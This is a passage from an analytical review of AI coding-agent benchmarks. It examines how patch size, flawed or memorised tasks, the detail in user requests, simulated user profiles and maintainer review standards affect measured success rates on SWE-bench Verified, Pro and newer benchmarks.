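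The 2024 success rates on multi-file tasks are now far out of date. If Mythos 5 attempted all 500 Verified tasks, it failed about 22. Even if all 22 were among the 71 multi-file tasks, it solved more than two-thirds of those, compared with a quarter for the best system in December 2024. Mythos 5 also solved 80% of the tasks in Pro, whose patches all span multiple files.

All three Claude models score 15 to 19 points lower on Pro than on Verified, as we would expect if larger patches are harder. But Pro also differs from Verified in its languages, projects and share of new features. Kim and colleagues' RealSWE study found that every model tested resolved a smaller share of feature requests than of bug fixes. Feature requests have larger patches, but they may also be harder because the agent has to design something new.

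### Flawed and memorised tasks

Errors in the benchmarks make the comparison between Verified and Pro less reliable. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and judged that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the best engineer or model. In most of these, the tests required details or features that the task description did not mention.

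Mythos 5's score of 95.5% is hard to reconcile with that finding. Even if all of its roughly 22 failures were among the 82 flawed tasks, it passed at least about 60 of them. Some of these may have been more solvable than OpenAI thought. The model may also have seen the fixes during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce exact details of some tasks, including parts of the gold patch.

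Memorisation may help more with small patches than with large ones. OpenAI's three published examples of recalled fixes each change only a few lines. OpenAI found fewer signs of memorisation in Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch. Pro's patches are 12 times as long on average, so they would be harder to reproduce word for word even if a model had seen them.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors. OpenAI's 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark.

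Pro has similar problems. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement in February, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. If that is right, all of Mythos 5's failures on Pro could be on broken tasks. The lower scores on Pro are therefore weak evidence that larger patches make its tasks harder.

### Longer tasks

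Two studies from November 2026 tested newer models on much longer tasks. Goel and colleagues also analysed 932 passing patches from DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks mostly involve adding features. If all 18 models attempted every task, they solved about 46% on average, compared with about 77% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE patches have about six times as many separate blocks of changed code as Verified patches. The same agents were tested on both benchmarks, so the gap comes from the tasks, but the tasks differ in kind as well as size.

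*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, nearly 80 times as many as the median SWE-bench Verified patch, but the median task description has only 148 words. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The other five models scored between 32% and 46.5%.

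These scores are not resolved rates, because Pigott gives partial credit for partly completed tasks. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five attempts. Agents can therefore do much of the work in changes of several hundred lines, but they rarely complete it reliably. Pigott also chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so the scores don't show how agents would do on typical changes of this size.

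## Experiments that keep the fix the same and change the rest of the task

Success rates by patch size mix the effect of size with the effects of other differences between tasks. In 2026, several research teams avoided this problem by keeping the tasks, reference patches and tests the same and changing something else, such as how much information agents got about the bug. Any consistent difference in the results must then come from something other than patch size.

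### Finding the bug

The median fix in SWE-sweep is only 7 lines long, but agents have to find the bugs without bug reports. They receive a definition of which bugs count, and they cannot look up the fixes online or in the project's history. The best agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs, and an agent using Claude Opus 5 fixed 1.3%.

Lieret and colleagues then gave agents using two OpenAI models extra information about 684 of the bugs, from 20 of the 100 projects.

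| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to edit | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line ranges to edit | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Line ranges, one bug per run | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Issue reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue reports and line ranges | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Issue reports and line ranges, one bug per run | 87.3% | 82.9% |

The bugs and the developers' fixes are the same in every row, so patch size cannot explain why Sol's success rate ranges from 4.8% to 87.3%.

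Knowing what is wrong helped much more than knowing where to look. With the exact line ranges and a separate run for each bug, Sol fixed only 39.2% of the bugs, and adding the issue reports more than doubled that. Once Sol had the reports, the line ranges added just 2.8 percentage points. In about 41% of SWE-sweep's bugs, the code produces a wrong output, which only someone who knows the correct output would recognize as a bug. Sol also fixed 13.4% of the bugs in projects with fewer than 100,000 lines of code but only 1.2% in projects with more than 500,000, as we would expect if searching is the hard part.

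Working on many bugs at once lowered Luna's score more than Sol's. With the reports and line ranges provided, working on one bug per run raised Luna's score from 43.8% to 82.9% and Sol's from 78.1% to 87.3%. Part of the gain may come from the scoring rule. A bug counts as fixed only if the project's existing tests still pass, so if a combined run breaks one of those tests, none of that project's bugs count as fixed.

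The 4.7% does not measure how many real bugs the agent fixed, because an agent gets credit only for fixing the benchmark's reference bugs, which developers had already fixed. Language models that examined Sol's patches counted between 3,843 and 4,427 attempted bug fixes, while Sol fixed only about 190 of the reference bugs. The models did not judge whether the other fixes were correct, so it is unknown how many were useful.

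Some reference bugs may also be harder to notice than they seem in hindsight. Four of the researchers, who had already seen the issues and fixes, reviewed 50 of the bugs. In every case, at least three eventually agreed that an agent could recognise the bug from the project alone. The agents could have searched for longer, since none used more than 648 of the 1,000 steps allowed. More attempts helped only a little. On the five projects with the most bugs, ten separate attempts by Luna together fixed 4.1% of the bugs, compared with 1.6% for a single attempt.

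### What the request says

Developers usually give a coding agent less information than benchmark task descriptions contain. Kim and colleagues compared 718 opening requests from developers to coding agents with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the developer described only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse.

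The RealSWE benchmark measures how much the missing information matters. Each of its 381 task families takes one task from Verified or Pro and keeps the same gold patch and tests across several versions of the request. A language model sorted the sentences of each bug description into five types: the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment, and anything else. It sorted feature requests into three: the wanted feature, the motivation, and anything else. The model then rewrote the text as casual instructions, the most common style among real users, but left code and error messages unchanged. This let the researchers remove one type of information or change only the style.

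For the main comparison, each request contained either the problem alone or the problem with some extra detail, and the proportion of each type was about the same as in the real requests. Seven models attempted each task three times with the original description and three times with the realistic request.

| Model | Original description | Realistic request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
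| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

The average loss was 6.4 points. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kim and colleagues found that the shift between MiMo and Qwen was statistically significant, but MiMo's half-point lead is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the new ranking is better evidence that the two models are close than that MiMo is ahead.

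The loss was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for feature requests. A description of a feature already states what the software should do, whereas a user can report a failure without saying what should have happened. Further tests with four of the models support this explanation. Removing the extra details, the environment and the steps to reproduce a bug together lowered scores by an average of 1.8 points. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8.0 points. Only about 5% of the real bug-fix requests state the desired behaviour, compared with 74% of the benchmark descriptions. Rewriting a description in a casual style without removing information had no consistent effect.

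The results also help explain why agents do worse on feature requests, which have larger patches than bug fixes. With the original descriptions, the seven models solved an average of 52.9% of the bug fixes and 40.5% of the feature requests, a gap of 12.4 points. With realistic requests, the gap shrank to 6.9 points. The patches were the same, so nearly half of the original gap depended on the descriptions.

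Some of the lost points may come from reasonable fixes that the tests rejected, because the tests check one particular solution and a short request may not specify it. This is especially likely for Pro tasks, where the researchers added the requirements that the tests check to the description and then removed parts of the description. A real user could correct a wrong guess in the next message, but these agents received only one request. The seven models also did not include the strongest available, which may be better at inferring what a user wants.

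Ma and colleagues did the opposite, adding information to the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Their agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and attempted all 500 tasks in each setting. In some settings it received a formal specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, written so that a program can check it.

| What the agent had besides the issue | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| Files and functions to edit | 88.2% |
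| A formal specification that it had to write itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured prose | 97.8% |

Knowing the location added 3.2 points, close to the 2.8 points that Sol gained from line ranges in SWE-sweep when it already had the issue reports. A correct specification added 9 to 13 points across three programs for checking specifications, partly because it reveals which functions to change.

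Both location results come mainly from small fixes, so they do not rule out Rondon and colleagues' argument that code spread over many places is harder to find. The specifications also had an advantage over an ordinary request, because the language model that wrote them had seen the gold patch and the hidden tests. They may settle details that the issue leaves open, and OpenAI identified such gaps as a flaw in many Verified tasks. The gain therefore shows how much difficulty comes from not knowing exactly what the tests require, but not how much a specification written by an ordinary user would help.

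### Who gives the instructions

In SWE-Journey, the benchmark of 30 long tasks with model-written reference patches, an agent learns the requirements through conversation with a user. Deng and colleagues had a language model play the user with four profiles, based on records of real users working with coding agents. They tested 13 models on the same 30 tasks with each profile and measured the share of tests for the requested features that passed when the session ended.

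| Simulated user | Average turns per session | Required tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 13.6 | 23.0% |
| Product manager | 7.8 | 30.5% |
| New developer | 25.8 | 35.6% |
| Software architect | 25.9 | 78.5% |

The simulated architect agrees on an approach before the work starts, explains technical constraints and checks the results systematically. The non-coder describes symptoms, may start with a mistaken idea of what is needed, changes direction later and cannot check the code. With the architect, Claude Opus 5 passed 93.6% of the required tests, so most of the work was within its ability.

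Deng and colleagues also gave 11 of the models all the requirements at once. Each model did worse than it had in conversation with the architect, but better than with any of the other three users. The low score with the non-coder therefore comes at least partly from how the agent received the requirements.

The 55.5-point gap between the architect and the non-coder reflects more than expertise, because the profiles also differ in how much information the user gives, how the user checks the work and whether the goal changes. The researchers chose a less cooperative non-coder, one who changes direction, because the profile would otherwise have been very similar to the product manager's. They had only 27 records of real non-coders to work from.

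A simulated user may also behave differently from a person. The model playing the user could check whether the current code passed the tests for each part of the task. A separate model screened its messages for leaked answers, but a simulated architect who reports failures precisely may still give better feedback than a real one could. Sessions could end early if the simulated user lost confidence in the agent. Each task has many parts, so the less expert users may never have clearly asked for some of the missing features.

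### Large patches with a small tested core

A large patch can contain a small change in behaviour. Ma and colleagues compared the gold patches in Verified with those in Pro's 266 Python tasks. The two sets contain different tasks, so this isn't an experiment, but it helps explain why a patch ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard.

| Average per task | SWE-bench Verified | Pro's Python tasks |
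|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 14.3 | 145.5 |
| Files | 1.25 | 3.42 |
| Hunks | 2.44 | 9.84 |
| Functions in the formal specification | 1.41 | 1.22 |

The researchers wrote a formal specification only for the functions whose behaviour the tests check, rather than for every function the patch edits. A typical Pro patch changes one behaviour, then updates the many places that use the changed code, along with routine supporting code. Only a few of its edits affect what the tests check. The median Pro patch in this group has 73.5 changed lines, near the top of the range of 30 to 80 lines estimated earlier for the whole benchmark.

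The function counts come from Nagini, one of the three checking programs. With one of the other two, the average is 1.06 for Pro and 1.22 for Verified; with the other, it is 1.14 for Pro and 1.10 for Verified. Ma and colleagues could not build a valid specification for 22 of the Pro tasks with any of the programs, mostly because the patches only rename or move code. Leaving those tasks out would raise Pro's Nagini average to at most about 1.3, still below Verified's. The tested behaviour therefore involves about the same number of functions in both benchmarks, even though their patches differ in length.

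Despite these counts, the rest of a Pro patch may still be difficult and necessary. Pro's patches touch several times as many functions as Verified's, and an agent can break the program by missing one of the places that use the changed code. The number of functions in a specification also doesn't measure how hard each one is to write. The comparison covers only three Python projects, so Pro's tasks in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript could be different.

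### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

The standard for success can also change while the patch stays the same. In March 2026, METR published a review in which four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified judged 296 pull requests written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR adjusted the results for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that their projects had already merged. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was on average 24 percentage points below the score from the automated tests.

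The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the reported problem. The developers' patches in METR's sample averaged about 17 changed lines, so even small fixes can be hard to complete to a project's standards. But the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human contributors normally do, and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

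Ma and colleagues found a similar gap with a newer model by using a stricter automatic check. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of Verified, and a language model then wrote extra tests to find differences in behaviour between each passing patch and the developers' fix. Only 58.2% of the tasks still had a patch with no detected difference. Some of the differences may be acceptable, since the check treats the developers' behaviour as the only correct one.
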